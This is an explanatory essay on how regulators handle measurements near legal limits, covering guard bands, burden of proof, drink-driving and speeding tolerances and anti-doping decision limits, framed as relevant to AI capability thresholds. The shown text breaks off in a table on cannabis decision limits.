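# Who gets the benefit of the doubt when a measurement falls near a legal limit: precedents and their use for AI capability thresholds

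## Results near a limit and the three rules for deciding them

Many laws and safety policies set a *limit*, a value that no one may exceed, such as a maximum driving speed, pesticide level in food, or dust level in workshop air. Checking whether someone has exceeded a limit requires a measurement, and no measurement is exact. This doesn't matter when the result is far from the limit, but when it is close, the true value could be on either side, and some rule has to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt.

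Regulators of road traffic, sport, food, workplaces, vehicles and medicines have different rules for who gets the benefit of the doubt when a measurement falls near a limit. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers and governments have begun to name *dangerous-capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. A developer who reports that a model is just below such a threshold is in much the same position as a factory that reports 47 against a limit of 50. How much such a report is worth depends on the uncertainty of the measurement and on the rule chosen for deciding results near the limit.

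### How metrologists describe the doubt

The usual treatment of results near a limit comes from metrology, the science of measurement. A joint committee of eight international organisations set it out in *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued. The guide starts from the fact that nobody observes a true value. An inspector infers from a reading where the true value probably lies, so any statement that an item complies has some chance of being wrong.

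The *standard uncertainty* of a measured result is the standard deviation that describes how far the result may lie from the true value. The *expanded uncertainty* is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor, usually 2. With a factor of 2, the result plus or minus the expanded uncertainty gives an interval that contains the true value with about 95% confidence, provided the errors follow a normal distribution.

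Suppose a limit is 50 and the instrument has a standard uncertainty of 3, which gives an expanded uncertainty of 6. The true value probably lies between 41 and 53 if the result is 47, and between 47 and 59 if the result is 53. Both intervals contain 50. With no other information about the item, a result of 47 leaves a 16% chance that the true value is over the limit, and a result of 53 leaves the same chance that it is not.

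Whoever decides such a case can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful finding* is a decision that someone exceeded the limit when they did not, and a *missed breach* is a decision that someone stayed within the limit when they exceeded it. In the trade literature these are known as producer's risk and consumer's risk, after the party each error usually harms. A producer cannot sell a good item that has failed its test, and a consumer relies on a bad item that has passed.

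The standard uncertainty leaves out some sources of error. OIML's 2012 guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error that it recognises. If a test reads consistently low for a reason nobody has noticed, the stated uncertainty will not reflect that error. The guide also assumes that the quantity being measured has essentially one true value, which is more plausible for mercury in water than for the abilities of an AI model. Finally, it treats the limit as a fixed number. Whether 50 was the right limit is a separate uncertainty, which the guide mentions for food safety and environmental protection but does not address.

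### One example under three rules

The quickest way to decide, called the *simple rule*, is to compare the result with the limit and ignore the uncertainty, so 47 passes and 53 fails. Metrologists also call this shared risk, which OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) defines as an agreement between the parties that neither will gain or lose from how they treat uncertainty.

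The alternative is for the authorities to act at a measured value set some distance from the limit. This value is the *decision limit*, and the gap between it and the limit is the *guard band*.

The size of the gap follows from how sure the authorities want to be. Suppose that an item sits at exactly 50, the highest lawful value. Repeated readings of it would scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, and one reading in twenty would come out more than 1.645 standard deviations too high. Since 1.645 × 3 is 4.9, a lawful item gives a reading above 54.9 at most 5% of the time, and an inspector who sees such a reading can call the breach proved at 95% confidence. By the same reasoning downwards, only a reading below 45.1 proves compliance. (The multiplier is 1.645, and not the 2 of the expanded uncertainty, because each proof has to exclude an error in one direction only.)

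The remaining rules differ in which of those two proofs the authorities demand. Under *doubt to the regulated party*, they find a breach only if the result exceeds the limit by more than the uncertainty. The decision limit is 54.9, so 47 and 53 both pass. OIML's 2012 guide calls this guarded rejection and describes it as suited to cases where "one wants clear evidence that a limit has been exceeded" before acting against someone.

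*Doubt against the regulated party* means that the authorities accept compliance only if the result is below the limit by more than the uncertainty. The decision limit moves down to 45.1, so both results now fail. The item with a reading of 47 is most likely not over the limit, but the authorities treat it as though it were, because its owner has not shown that it is under. The guide calls this guarded acceptance.

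So the same two readings from one instrument, judged against one limit, can give two passes, two failures, or one of each, depending on the rule. With a limit of 50, the rule determines whether any result between 45.1 and 54.9 passes, a range of almost ten units.

### The price of a guard band

A guard band lowers the risk of one error by raising the risk of the other. The table gives the chance that the authorities treat an item as over the limit, for various true values. Items with true values up to 50 are lawful, so for them this chance is the rate of wrongful findings. Items with true values above 50 are in breach, and the rate of missed breaches is 100% minus the chance shown.

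| True value | Simple rule | Doubt to the regulated party | Doubt against the regulated party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 45.1 | 5% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 47 | 16% | 0.4% | 74% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 53 | 84% | 26% | 99.6% |
| 54.9 | 95% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 59.9 | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Under the rule that gives the doubt to the regulated party, an innocent party runs at most a 5% risk of a wrongful finding, but some breaches are missed. An item with a true value of 54.9, well over the limit of 50, goes undetected half the time, because half its readings fall below the decision limit. The chance of a missed breach falls to 5% only when the true value is near 59.9, so this rule reliably detects breaches only from about 60.

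Reversing the rule shifts the burden of measurement uncertainty to the regulated party. A factory with a true value of 45.1 complies with the law but still fails half its tests. To pass 95% of the time, it must lower its true value to 40.1, a fifth below the legal limit. Whether that is an injustice or a reasonable safety margin depends on what the limit protects.

The simple rule splits the errors evenly for an item right at the limit, but its error rates for other items depend on the instrument's uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty were 10 instead of 3, an item with a true value of 60 would pass about one test in six, and nothing in the rule would reveal this. The simple rule therefore usually comes with a cap on the uncertainty. In an example from OIML's 2012 guide, officials who verify measuring instruments may compare the error they find directly with the permitted error, as long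 as their expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of that permitted error. Electrical testing laboratories go further, controlling their equipment, surroundings and staff so tightly that they treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible and do not calculate it.

A more confident finding needs a wider band. The same guide gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit enforced with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was over the limit, they should act only on readings from about 107 km/h. At 95%, they could act on readings from 103.4 km/h. The radar is the same in both cases, so the difference of about 3.5 km/h comes entirely from how much risk of a wrongful ticket the police accept.

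Scarce data also widen the band. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory screens animal products for the steroid nandrolone, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds known amounts close to the threshold to ten clean samples, measures them, and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the true spread, so the multiplier for 95% rises from 1.645 to 1.83 and the decision limit from 2.33 to 2.37. This increase is small, but it grows quickly with fewer than ten samples.

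Only better measurement reduces both errors at once. If the standard uncertainty in the main example falls from 3 to 1.5, a measured value of 52.5 or more proves a breach and one of 47.5 or less proves compliance. The true value at which the lenient rule catches 95% of breaches drops from 59.9 to 54.9.

All these percentages treat the reading as the only evidence, but often there is more. Suppose past inspections show that the true values of such items cluster around 40 with a standard deviation of 4. Items over 50 are then rare, so a reading of 53 is more likely than before to come from an item under the limit that was measured too high. Combining the reading with the inspection record by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a best estimate of 48.3 and a 24% chance that the item is over the limit, compared with 84% from the reading alone.

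OIML's 2012 guide allows for such prior knowledge and distinguishes the risk of error for one measured item from the error rate across all the items a process produces. Few legal decision rules could use prior knowledge as fully as the guide allows, since a driver would be unlikely to accept a conviction based partly on how other drivers behave. Prior knowledge still matters when setting a rule, because the same guard band produces few mistakes if most of the population is far from the limit and many if much of it is close.

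### Why it matters who makes the claim

Engineers who buy and sell machined parts face this problem daily. Their default rule, set out in the standard ISO 14253-1, is that uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying conformity or nonconformity". ISO reviewed the current edition, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), in 2023 and kept it in force. India adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces the full text.

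A supplier who wants to show that a part meets an upper limit of 50 must therefore produce a reading below 45.1, and a customer who wants to reject the part must produce one above 54.9. If both get a reading of 53 on equally good instruments, the supplier cannot certify the part and the customer cannot send it back. The standard calls the range between the two decision limits the uncertainty zone. A result in this zone counts as rejection when someone is trying to prove conformity, and as acceptance when someone is trying to prove nonconformity.

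The standard acknowledges a problem for resellers, who are first customers and then suppliers. A reseller holding a part that reads 53 can neither prove to the supplier that it is bad nor show the next buyer that it is good. The standard suggests that the reseller could pass on the supplier's own proof of conformity. Hiring an outside laboratory does not help, because the uncertainty still counts against whoever commissioned the measurement.

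Both proofs require 95% confidence unless the parties agree in writing on another figure. Earlier editions used a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, which would put the decision limits in the example at 44 and 56. OIML's 2012 guide still describes that version. In 2017 ISO replaced the fixed factor with the 95% probability to keep the risk constant. According to an annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the older method could raise production costs unnecessarily.

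When the principle is applied to public regulation, the outcome near a limit depends on who is making the claim. An inspector who wants to fine a factory is claiming a breach and so bears the doubt, as does a company that must show compliance before it may sell a product. When a legislature chooses between allowing something until someone proves a breach and forbidding it until someone proves compliance, it also chooses which side of the limit the guard band goes on, even if it never considered measurement. Lawyers would call the claimant's obligation the burden of proof and the confidence level the standard of proof.

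ISO 14253-1 does not transfer perfectly to regulation, however. It assumes that the party with something to prove also does the measuring, or at least pays for it. Uncertainty puts that party at a disadvantage, so it has both the incentive and the means to reduce it. But in regulation, a company may run the tests while the state carries the burden of proof, and then the company benefits from the uncertainty in its own measurements.

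### A choice that metrology leaves to others

The calculations so far don't favour one rule over another, and metrologists acknowledge this. OIML's 2012 guide describes the choice of limits and decision limits as a matter of "business or policy decisions" outside its scope. Phillips and Krystek (2014) make the same distinction for industry in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, treating the evaluation of uncertainty as technical work and the selection of a decision rule as a business decision about costs.

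*Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment*, the Eurachem/CITAC guide for chemical laboratories (second edition, edited by Williams and Magnusson, 2021), explains how to judge compliance once the laboratory has a measured value, an uncertainty and a decision rule. According to the guide, guard bands can improve the probability of correct acceptance or of correct rejection. Chemistry does not determine which of these to improve.

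In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt From Uncertainty?*, John Hall (2012) of the National Fire Protection Association, an American safety body, describes the many ways in which a procedure for determining compliance can shift the benefit of the doubt from one interested party to another. The paper appeared in a volume on fire tests from the standards body ASTM International. Laboratories, enforcement authorities and manufacturers in that field all use uncertainty in their own ways. Hall's framing shows that no such procedure is neutral. Even the simple rule gives somebody the benefit of the doubt in each case, since an item that reads 49 against a limit of 50 gets it and one that reads 51 does not.

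Each rule implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful finding is compared with a missed breach. If the authorities act only when they are 95% sure of a breach, they behave as if one wrongful finding were as bad as nineteen missed breaches. Insisting on 95% confidence of compliance implies the reverse, that one missed breach is as bad as nineteen wrongful findings. The simple rule treats the two errors as equally bad. It would be strange to weigh them the same way for a parking fine and a toxin in baby food, and better instruments cannot determine how to weigh them.

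Contracts avoid part of the difficulty because the buyer and the seller can bargain and agree on how to share the risk. In public regulation, the people who eat the food or breathe the air have made no such agreement, so the authority that picks the rule is also deciding for them.

A laboratory can also decline to decide. Williams and Magnusson added rules to their second edition that allow a conditional or inconclusive result, so a laboratory could report 53 as neither a pass nor a failure. This is honest and gives everyone a reason to measure again. But in the meantime the product must either stay on the shelf or come off it, and either choice gives one side the benefit of the doubt.

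Comparing how different fields handle results near a limit requires asking four questions about each field. The first is who measures, since that party controls how large the uncertainty is and often knows more about it than anyone else. The second is who bears the burden of proof, and whether they must prove a breach or compliance, because this determines whether the decision limit is above or below the legal limit. The third is what follows from a finding. A ban from a sport is more serious than a second inspection, and a more serious consequence is the usual argument for a wider guard band in favour of the accused. The fourth is how large the guard band is, in the units of the limit, and whether it comes from a measured uncertainty or is a round number chosen for convenience.

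## Tolerances in drink-driving and speeding enforcement

In road traffic cases, the police own the instrument and the state has to prove the breach, often beyond reasonable doubt. The penalty can also be severe. In Great Britain, a driver just over the alcohol limit normally loses their licence for at least a year. Unsurprisingly, most countries give the driver the benefit of the doubt. Some subtract an allowance for measurement error from each result, others build it into the limit, and at least two American states have passed laws requiring courts to ignore it. In speeding cases, much of what drivers call the tolerance has nothing to do with measurement.

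### From a breath sample to a charge

British police start with a roadside breath test, which can justify an arrest but not a conviction. At the police station the driver blows twice into an evidential machine, and the police must by law use the lower reading. The legal limit is 35 micrograms (µg) of alcohol per 100 ml of breath, but the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles prosecutions in England and Wales, does not prosecute drivers whose lower reading is below 40 µg. The 40 µg figure in its *Road Traffic* guidance comes from a 1983 Home Office circular.

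The limit is 35 µg, the decision limit is 40 µg, and the guard band is 5 µg, or a seventh of the limit. The circular was meant to ensure that anyone prosecuted really was over the limit. It is a policy about charging, and the offence itself still begins just above 35 µg. The penalty bands in the Sentencing Council's *Excess Alcohol drive attempt to drive* therefore start at 36 µg and include readings that prosecutors never bring to court.

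OIML's recommendation for evidential breath analysers, R 126, sets *maximum permissible errors*, the largest errors an instrument may show and still pass its checks. The maximum is 0.02 mg per litre or 5% of the true value for a new instrument, and 0.03 mg per litre or 7.5% for one already in service, whichever is greater in each case. At the British limit of 35 µg per 100 ml, the in-service maximum is 3 µg per 100 ml. An instrument that only just passed could therefore read 38 for a driver at exactly 35, which would leave 2 µg of the 5 µg guard band.

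Those 2 µg are useful because the test measures breath as a substitute for blood. According to *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol* (Jones and Cowan, 2020), the British government set its breath limit by assuming that blood holds 2,300 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. It divided the blood limit of 80 mg per 100 ml by 2,300 and rounded the result, 34.78 µg, up to 35. But the ratio varies between people. In 100 volunteers who had finished absorbing the alcohol, the average was 2,382 and the lowest was 2,125.

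For the volunteer with the lowest ratio, 35 µg in the breath would mean only 74 mg in the blood, which is lawful, while 40 µg would mean 85 mg, which is over the limit. The guard band is therefore wide enough for everyone in the sample, provided that the machine is accurate. If the machine reads 3 µg too high, a reading of 40 µg would mean only 79 mg in that volunteer's blood, and the guard band would no longer be enough. The ratio can be lower still while the body is absorbing alcohol. Defendants still can't rely on their personal ratio, because Parliament set a separate limit for breath partly to avoid such arguments.

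Taking the lower of two readings helps the driver a little more. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a driver whose true level is exactly 40 has a 50% chance of getting 40 or higher on one reading, but only a 25% chance of doing so on both.

### Subtracting the doubt from each result

For blood samples, the laboratory makes the allowance before the prosecutor sees the result. A minister described the method in a written answer recorded in Hansard (1981), the official report of the British Parliament. Laboratories subtract 6 mg when the average of their analyses is between 11 and 100 mg per 100 ml, and 6% when it is higher, then report that the driver had "not less than" the remaining figure. An average of 86 mg is therefore reported as "not less than 80", which does not prove an offence because the driver must be over the limit of 80. An average of 87 mg is reported as "not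 less than 81", which is enough.

The minister also explained that the 6 mg deduction covers at least three times the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a share of the result. That implies a standard uncertainty of 2 mg or less near the limit. If it is 2 mg, a driver at exactly 80 mg would get a result above 86 mg about once in 740 tests. A deduction of 3.3 mg would be enough for 95% confidence, so the standard is demanding, which may be appropriate when a driver could lose their licence.

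In *Factors Affecting Non-Prosecution of Over the Limit Motorists in Great Britain*, Denney argued in the 1990s that the 6 mg deduction was left over from older chemical methods, and that 2 mg would suit gas chromatography, which is much more precise. That seems right on the minister's reasoning, since a deduction of three standard deviations should shrink when the standard deviation does. Laboratories still deduct 6%, now described as being for fairness. The charging threshold also depends on whether the driver gives breath or blood. At the official ratio, the breath charging level of 40 µg corresponds to 92 mg in blood, but a driver who gives blood can be charged from 87 mg.

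For drugs the deduction can be half the measured value. The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic laboratories in England and Wales, gives the example of a measured 22 µg per litre that the laboratory may report as not less than 11, at 99.7% confidence. This helps the court by giving it a single figure that already allows for measurement uncertainty. The risk is that someone uses the wrong figure, because in a case that isn't about driving the same laboratory might report 22, with no deduction. The regulator warns against comparing that number with the legal limit.

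American and other jurisdictions use rougher tolerances. Some subtract 0.015 from a result, and some with a limit of 0.08 don't prosecute until 0.09 or 0.10, according to Jones and Cowan. Dropping the third decimal is also common. This helps a driver with a result of 0.089 where the offence is to exceed 0.08, because the result becomes 0.08. It doesn't help where the offence is to have 0.08 or more, as in Washington State.

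### Building the doubt into the limit

Germany builds the allowance for measurement error into the limit. Since a 1990 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, a car driver with 1.1 per mille (1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood) counts as absolutely unfit to drive, and the prosecution needs no evidence of bad driving. The court took 1.0 as the level at which nobody can drive safely and added 0.1 for this error. Trial courts compare the average laboratory result with 1.1 and subtract nothing, because a deduction would allow for the same error twice.

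Before 1990 the figure was 1.3, made up of a base of 1.1 and a margin of 0.2. The court lowered the base and also halved the margin because laboratories had become more consistent. So better measurement led directly to a stricter limit, the adjustment that Denney wanted and Britain didn't make.

This design is easy to use, and from outside it looks like the simple rule. It works poorly when laboratories differ, because the 0.1 is the same for an excellent laboratory and a mediocre one. If laboratories become less accurate, drivers bear the extra error until a court revisits the figure.

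### Making the reading conclusive

In Alaska it is a crime to drive with at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. The state's 2008 manual put the uncertainty of its breath-testing instrument at 0.005 either way. Clark (2013), in *The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results*, traces how the law came to disregard that uncertainty. A 1987 decision, *Barcott*, held that due process requires courts to consider the margin of error, and for years the state credited that margin to the driver. In 1996 the legislature provided that the "working tolerance" of a properly calibrated and approved instrument does not affect the result.

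Alaska's courts have had trouble deciding whether the offence is the test result itself or the driver's actual alcohol level. In 1999 the court of appeals decided it was the test result, so the test's accuracy hardly mattered. In 2002 it went back to treating the result as evidence of the driver's alcohol level, but a 2004 statute overrode that decision. *Valentine v. State* (2009) is the best-known later case, but it concerned delayed absorption, which can put a driver who has just been drinking under the limit at the wheel and over it by the time of the test. The Alaska Supreme Court held that excluding evidence of this violated due process where the prosecution relied on a chemical test. It did not decide whether the legislature may exclude evidence of the test's working tolerance.

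Clark illustrates the oddity with a hypothetical defendant. Twenty witnesses and a video prove that she drank four beers, which could not have raised her alcohol level above 0.070, but the machine reads 0.080. She may tell the jury about the beers, but not that a reading of 0.080 represents a range of possible levels, the one fact that would reconcile her account with the reading. Under a similar Delaware statute, the test result counts as the actual concentration regardless of any margin of error.

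These laws avoid wrongful findings only by definition. The legislature is free to forbid producing a reading of 0.080, and a driver with a true level of 0.078 who produces one is then guilty. But the danger on the road comes from the alcohol in the driver's body, and the same driver might blow 0.077 a few minutes later. Clark proposes requiring several breath samples, which would reduce the random part of the error for little money.

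### The Washington order on uncertainty figures

Washington State had the opposite dispute, over whether a court may admit a breath-test reading reported without its uncertainty. Leslie Fausto and Brett Ballow, charged separately with drink-driving, argued that the state laboratory could calculate an uncertainty for every breath test and that their results should be inadmissible without one. The prosecution replied that nothing in the statute, the laboratory's protocols or the rules of evidence required an uncertainty calculation.

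Three district judges heard five days of testimony and agreed with the defendants in September 2010. King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* found that the laboratory let a machine stay in use with a systematic error, or bias, of up to 5% in either direction, and corrected results for that bias only on request. Both of a driver's readings could therefore be above 0.08 while the corrected average was below it. For instance, an average of 0.083 on a machine that reads 5% high corrects to 0.079. The order also found that the laboratory had done about 650 uncertainty calculations in a period with 25,000 to 30,000 breath tests.

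The judges listed drivers' results with their 99% intervals. One driver's average reading was 0.0875, with an interval from 0.0769 to 0.1007. The interval includes the limit of 0.08, so the reading leaves reasonable doubt if the standard is 99% confidence, but it would prove a breach at 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the middle of the interval, the chance that this driver was under 0.08 is about 3%. Another driver averaged 0.1505, just over the 0.15 threshold for heavier penalties, with an interval from 0.1387 to 0.1608. On the same assumption, that driver was slightly more likely to be under 0.15 than over it.

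The order required prosecutors to supply an uncertainty interval with every breath result they meant to use. Without one, the court would exclude the result if the defendant objected. The judges set no decision limit, however, so a jury could still convict when the interval straddled 0.08.

The county's superior court reversed the order, and the state Court of Appeals upheld the reversal in July 2013. Appelwick (2013), in *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division*, wrote for the court that forensic toxicologists generally accept breath results without intervals, and that uncertainty affects how much weight a jury gives a result rather than whether the jury may hear it. Judges may still exclude a particular unreliable result, but the burden of raising uncertainty falls on the defendant. This fits awkwardly with the state's duty to prove the offence, because it leaves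 a defendant without a good lawyer facing a result with no interval. The ruling mattered less in practice because the laboratory was by then calculating and publishing intervals for all its machines.

Courts in other states have ruled both ways. The King County judges relied on two older decisions that went further than their own. In 1978, Nebraska's Supreme Court held that a test should show the forbidden percentage "outside of any error or tolerance inherent in the testing process", which amounts to a guard band. In 1980, a Hawaii appeals court found that readings of 0.10 and 0.11 were insufficient on their own when the threshold was 0.10. After the Washington order, a Michigan trial court in *People v. Jabrocki* (2011) excluded a blood result that lacked an uncertainty figure.

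The idea has not become normal practice. The National District Attorneys Association's *Breath Testing for Prosecutors* (2025) says that most American breath programmes concentrate on the uncertainty of calibrating the instrument, not the uncertainty of the driver's own test. This omits the largest source of uncertainty, which the King County judges found to be the driver: how they breathe, how warm their breath is and how much of it they give.

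### Speeding: instrument error and discretion

Under British police guidance, enforcement normally starts at 10% plus 2 mph above the speed limit. The same guidance lists a smaller tolerance for the measuring device, so device error accounts for only part of this margin.

| Speed limit (mph) | Limit plus device tolerance | Enforcement normally starts | Instrument part | Discretion part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
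| 30 | 32 | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 2 | 5 |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 3 | 6 |

Discretion makes up more than half of the margin in every row. Police forces allow it for reasons such as limited court time and a wish to keep public support, which would apply even if the cameras were perfectly accurate. The guidance doesn't bind officers, and a driver doing 33 in a 30 zone cannot use it as a legal defence.

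Several continental countries write a deduction for the instrument into their rules and subtract it from every reading.

| Country and method | Deduction up to 100 km/h | Deduction above 100 km/h | Lowest whole reading that counts as speeding in a 50 km/h zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, stationary camera | 3 km/h | 3% | 54 |
| Switzerland, stationary radar | 5 km/h | 6 km/h, then 7 km/h above 150 | 56 |
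| France, stationary camera | 5 km/h | 5% | 56 |
| France, camera in a moving car | 10 km/h | 10% | 61 |

These figures depend on the equipment, as a measurement allowance should, and not on the driver's reason for speeding or the workload of the courts. France doubles the deduction when the camera is moving, because that measurement is harder. Leniency can then be set by a separate rule. Since 2024, a French driver less than 5 km/h over the limit after the deduction pays a fine but loses no licence points. Parliament or a ministry can debate such a rule openly, which is harder when the leniency is included in something called a tolerance.

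The British breath margin also mixes the two kinds. About 3 of its 5 µg match the instrument's permitted error. The rest is there to allow for biological variation or to avoid endless arguments in marginal cases, and nobody has officially said how much is for each purpose.

### Whether the tolerance becomes the limit

Critics of published tolerances say that people treat the higher figure as the real limit. Denney made a version of this complaint about alcohol, calculating that the effective British limit was nearer 110 mg than 80. Only 6 of the 27 mg he added came from the laboratory's deduction. The other 21 came from alcohol leaving the body during delays, first on the way to the police station and then while drivers waited to give a replacement blood sample. Eliminating the deduction would have left most of the gap between the legal and effective limits.

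There is little sign that drivers drink up to the tolerance. The UK government's *Enforcement Procedures against Drink Drivers and Other Offenders* (2012) gives blood levels for 389 car drivers killed in 2010. Of these, 23% were over 80 mg and 21% were over 100, so only about 2% fell in the range where the tolerance could have mattered. Arrested drivers in most countries average between 150 and 180 mg, according to Jones and Cowan. Both groups are skewed towards heavy drinkers, who crash more and attract more attention, so moderate drinkers who aim for 85 mg could be missing from the figures. But it is hard to see how anyone would aim for 85 mg, because people in a pub don't know their own level to within 6 mg.

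The objection has more force for speeding, because drivers know their speed and can hold the needle at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone. They can exceed the limit by less than this suggests, because international vehicle rules forbid speedometers from reading low and let them read high by up to 10% plus 4 km/h. A driver whose speedometer shows 35 mph is doing between about 30 and 35. The Australian state of Victoria cut its camera tolerance in 2002, and road deaths fell the following year. But the state also added camera hours and ran publicity campaigns around that time, soon after lowering the default urban speed limit, so the share of the fall due to the tolerance is unknown.

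If drivers do adjust to the tolerance, the discretionary part is the one to cut, since that would give the police some extra cases but would not punish people who were not speeding. Some of those people would be punished if the allowance for instrument error were removed.

### Lower limits and recent changes

Scotland removed an alcohol tolerance in December 2014, when it dropped its rule against prosecuting marginal cases on the same day that it lowered its breath limit from 35 to 22 µg. The Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014) reported criticism that prosecutors had made the change without consultation, though they kept discretion over borderline cases. Instruments in service are still permitted an error of 3 µg at the lower limit, so a reading of 23 could come from a driver at 20.

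The rest of the United Kingdom may face the same choice. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents' *Road safety factsheet* (2025) gave the blood limit in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as 80 mg in December 2025. The British Medical Association called this the highest in Europe in its February 2026 *Evidence to support the asks in our alcohol, drugs and driving consensus*. During 2026 the government was reviewing whether to lower the limit in England and Wales, according to *Alcohol & Driving Limits*, a guide from UK Drug Testing, which sells test kits. If the government adopted Scotland's breath limit of 22 µg and kept the 5 µg guard band, the allowance would grow from 14% of the limit to 23%. If it also lowered the blood limit to 50 mg and kept the 6 mg deduction, that allowance would grow from 7.5% to 12%.

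Since 29 December 2025, exceeding a speed limit by 50 km/h or more has been a criminal offence in France, even the first time. France still deducts the same 5 km/h or 5% from the measured speed as it does for an ordinary fine, so a driver near that threshold gets no more benefit of the doubt on a criminal charge than on a minor one.

New requirements for laboratories that analyse blood in drug-driving cases in England and Wales took effect on 2 April 2026, after what the Forensic Science Regulator's *Toxicology* (2026) describes as significant quality failures. Repeat measurements of a sample must now fall within 20% of their average, and the guidance recommends 15%. A laboratory that discards a calibration point should also check whether doing so moves any driver's result across the reporting threshold.

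An earlier incident shows why this matters for the deduction. The Forensic Science Regulator (2024) recorded that Key Forensic Services had used the same batch of reference material for three months both to calibrate its cannabis test and to check the calibration. An error in the batch could have gone unnoticed because it would have affected the calibration and the check in the same way. The company concluded that its results were still within the regulator's expanded uncertainty of 30%, and the regulator commissioned an independent review.

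## Decision limits in anti-doping tests

Like British blood-alcohol laboratories, anti-doping laboratories allow for measurement error before anyone accuses the athlete, but in anti-doping a single body sets the allowance for the whole world. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code and the list of prohibited substances, and sets the values at which its accredited laboratories report certain substances. These values matter because a first violation can bring a ban of two or four years, a large part of most athletes' careers.

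### Which substances need an allowance

Most prohibited substances have no limit. Any amount in an athlete's sample is normally a violation, so the laboratory only has to identify the substance, and uncertainty about its concentration makes no difference. (The laboratory could still mistake one substance for another, but a guard band around a number wouldn't prevent that.)

WADA tolerates a few substances up to a threshold concentration, often because athletes may take them as ordinary medicines. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) counts eight of these *threshold substances* in WADA's 2022 table. An older list from the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne, DSHS Köln's *Summary of Urinary Concentrations*, includes salbutamol for asthma, pseudoephedrine for colds, morphine, and a breakdown product of cannabis. For threshold substances,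 the laboratory has to show that the concentration is above the threshold, so the uncertainty of its measurement matters.

In practice the other substances also have a limit, which is the smallest amount the laboratory's equipment can detect. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?*, a critique of WADA's methods, points out that some laboratories can detect lower concentrations than others, so the same athlete might test positive in one and negative in another.

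WADA has dealt with part of this problem by setting *minimum reporting levels* for more than 30 substances that have no threshold. Laboratories don't report a positive below these levels. To allow for measurement error, they compare the athlete's sample with a reference sample containing 120% of the level, and report a positive only if the athlete's sample gives the stronger signal. For a level of 20 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml), the effective decision limit is 24 ng/ml.

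### The formula, worked for cannabis

WADA sets the decision limit for a threshold substance by adding a guard band to the threshold. The guard band is 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that WADA allows a laboratory, which gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt at 95% confidence.

For example, carboxy-THC, which laboratories measure in urine to detect cannabis use, has a threshold of 150 ng/ml. WADA's published figures imply a largest permitted standard uncertainty of 15 ng/ml. The guard band is therefore 1.645 × 15 = 24.7 ng/ml, which puts the decision limit at 174.7 ng/ml. The official decision limit was 175 ng/ml when WADA introduced this threshold in 2013, according to *Trends in Antidepressant, Anxiolytic, and Cannabinoid Use Among Italian Elite Athletes (2011–2023)*.

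The figure is now 180 because WADA rounds decision limits up to the second significant figure. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* reproduces the 2019 notice in which WADA clarified this. The current table is in technical document TD2022DL, which DSHS Köln's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists with the date 1 January 2026.

Rounding the decision limit up from 174.7 to 180 more than halves the chance that an athlete whose true level is exactly 150 will test above it, from 5% to 2.3%, if the laboratory only just meets WADA's standard. However, with the limit at 180, such a laboratory catches 95% of violations only when the true level is about 205 or higher.

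Even people who work in the field can confuse the two numbers. The *South African Institute of Drug-Free Sport Position Statement on CBD* describes 150 as the level that triggers a positive result and 180 as the level that determines the sanction. But reporting begins at 180, so a laboratory that measures 160 does not report a positive.

The threshold matters far more than the guard band. In May 2013 WADA raised the threshold for carboxy-THC from 15 ng/ml, where the decision limit had been 19, to 150. WADA bans cannabis only in competition, and it wanted to avoid catching athletes for earlier use. The change turned a result of 100 ng/ml from clearly positive to clearly negative, which no reasonable allowance for laboratory error could have done.

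### One allowance for every laboratory

WADA could have told each laboratory to use its own uncertainty instead of setting common decision limits. Laboratories already had to take uncertainty into account before the first table of decision limits came out in 2010. WADA (2018) dates the present rule to 1 September 2010. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) lists harmonisation between laboratories as a purpose of WADA's standards.

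The table shows how the fixed maximum affects three laboratories that differ only in precision. The second column gives the decision limit each would have if it used its own uncertainty figure. The other columns give each laboratory's chance of reporting an athlete at three true concentrations when the shared limit of 180 applies.

| Laboratory's standard uncertainty (ng/ml) | Decision limit from its own figure | Reported at a true 150 | Reported at a true 170 | Reported at a true 200 |
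|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 158.2 | under 0.1% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 166.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 98% |
| 15 | 174.7 | 2% | 25% | 91% |

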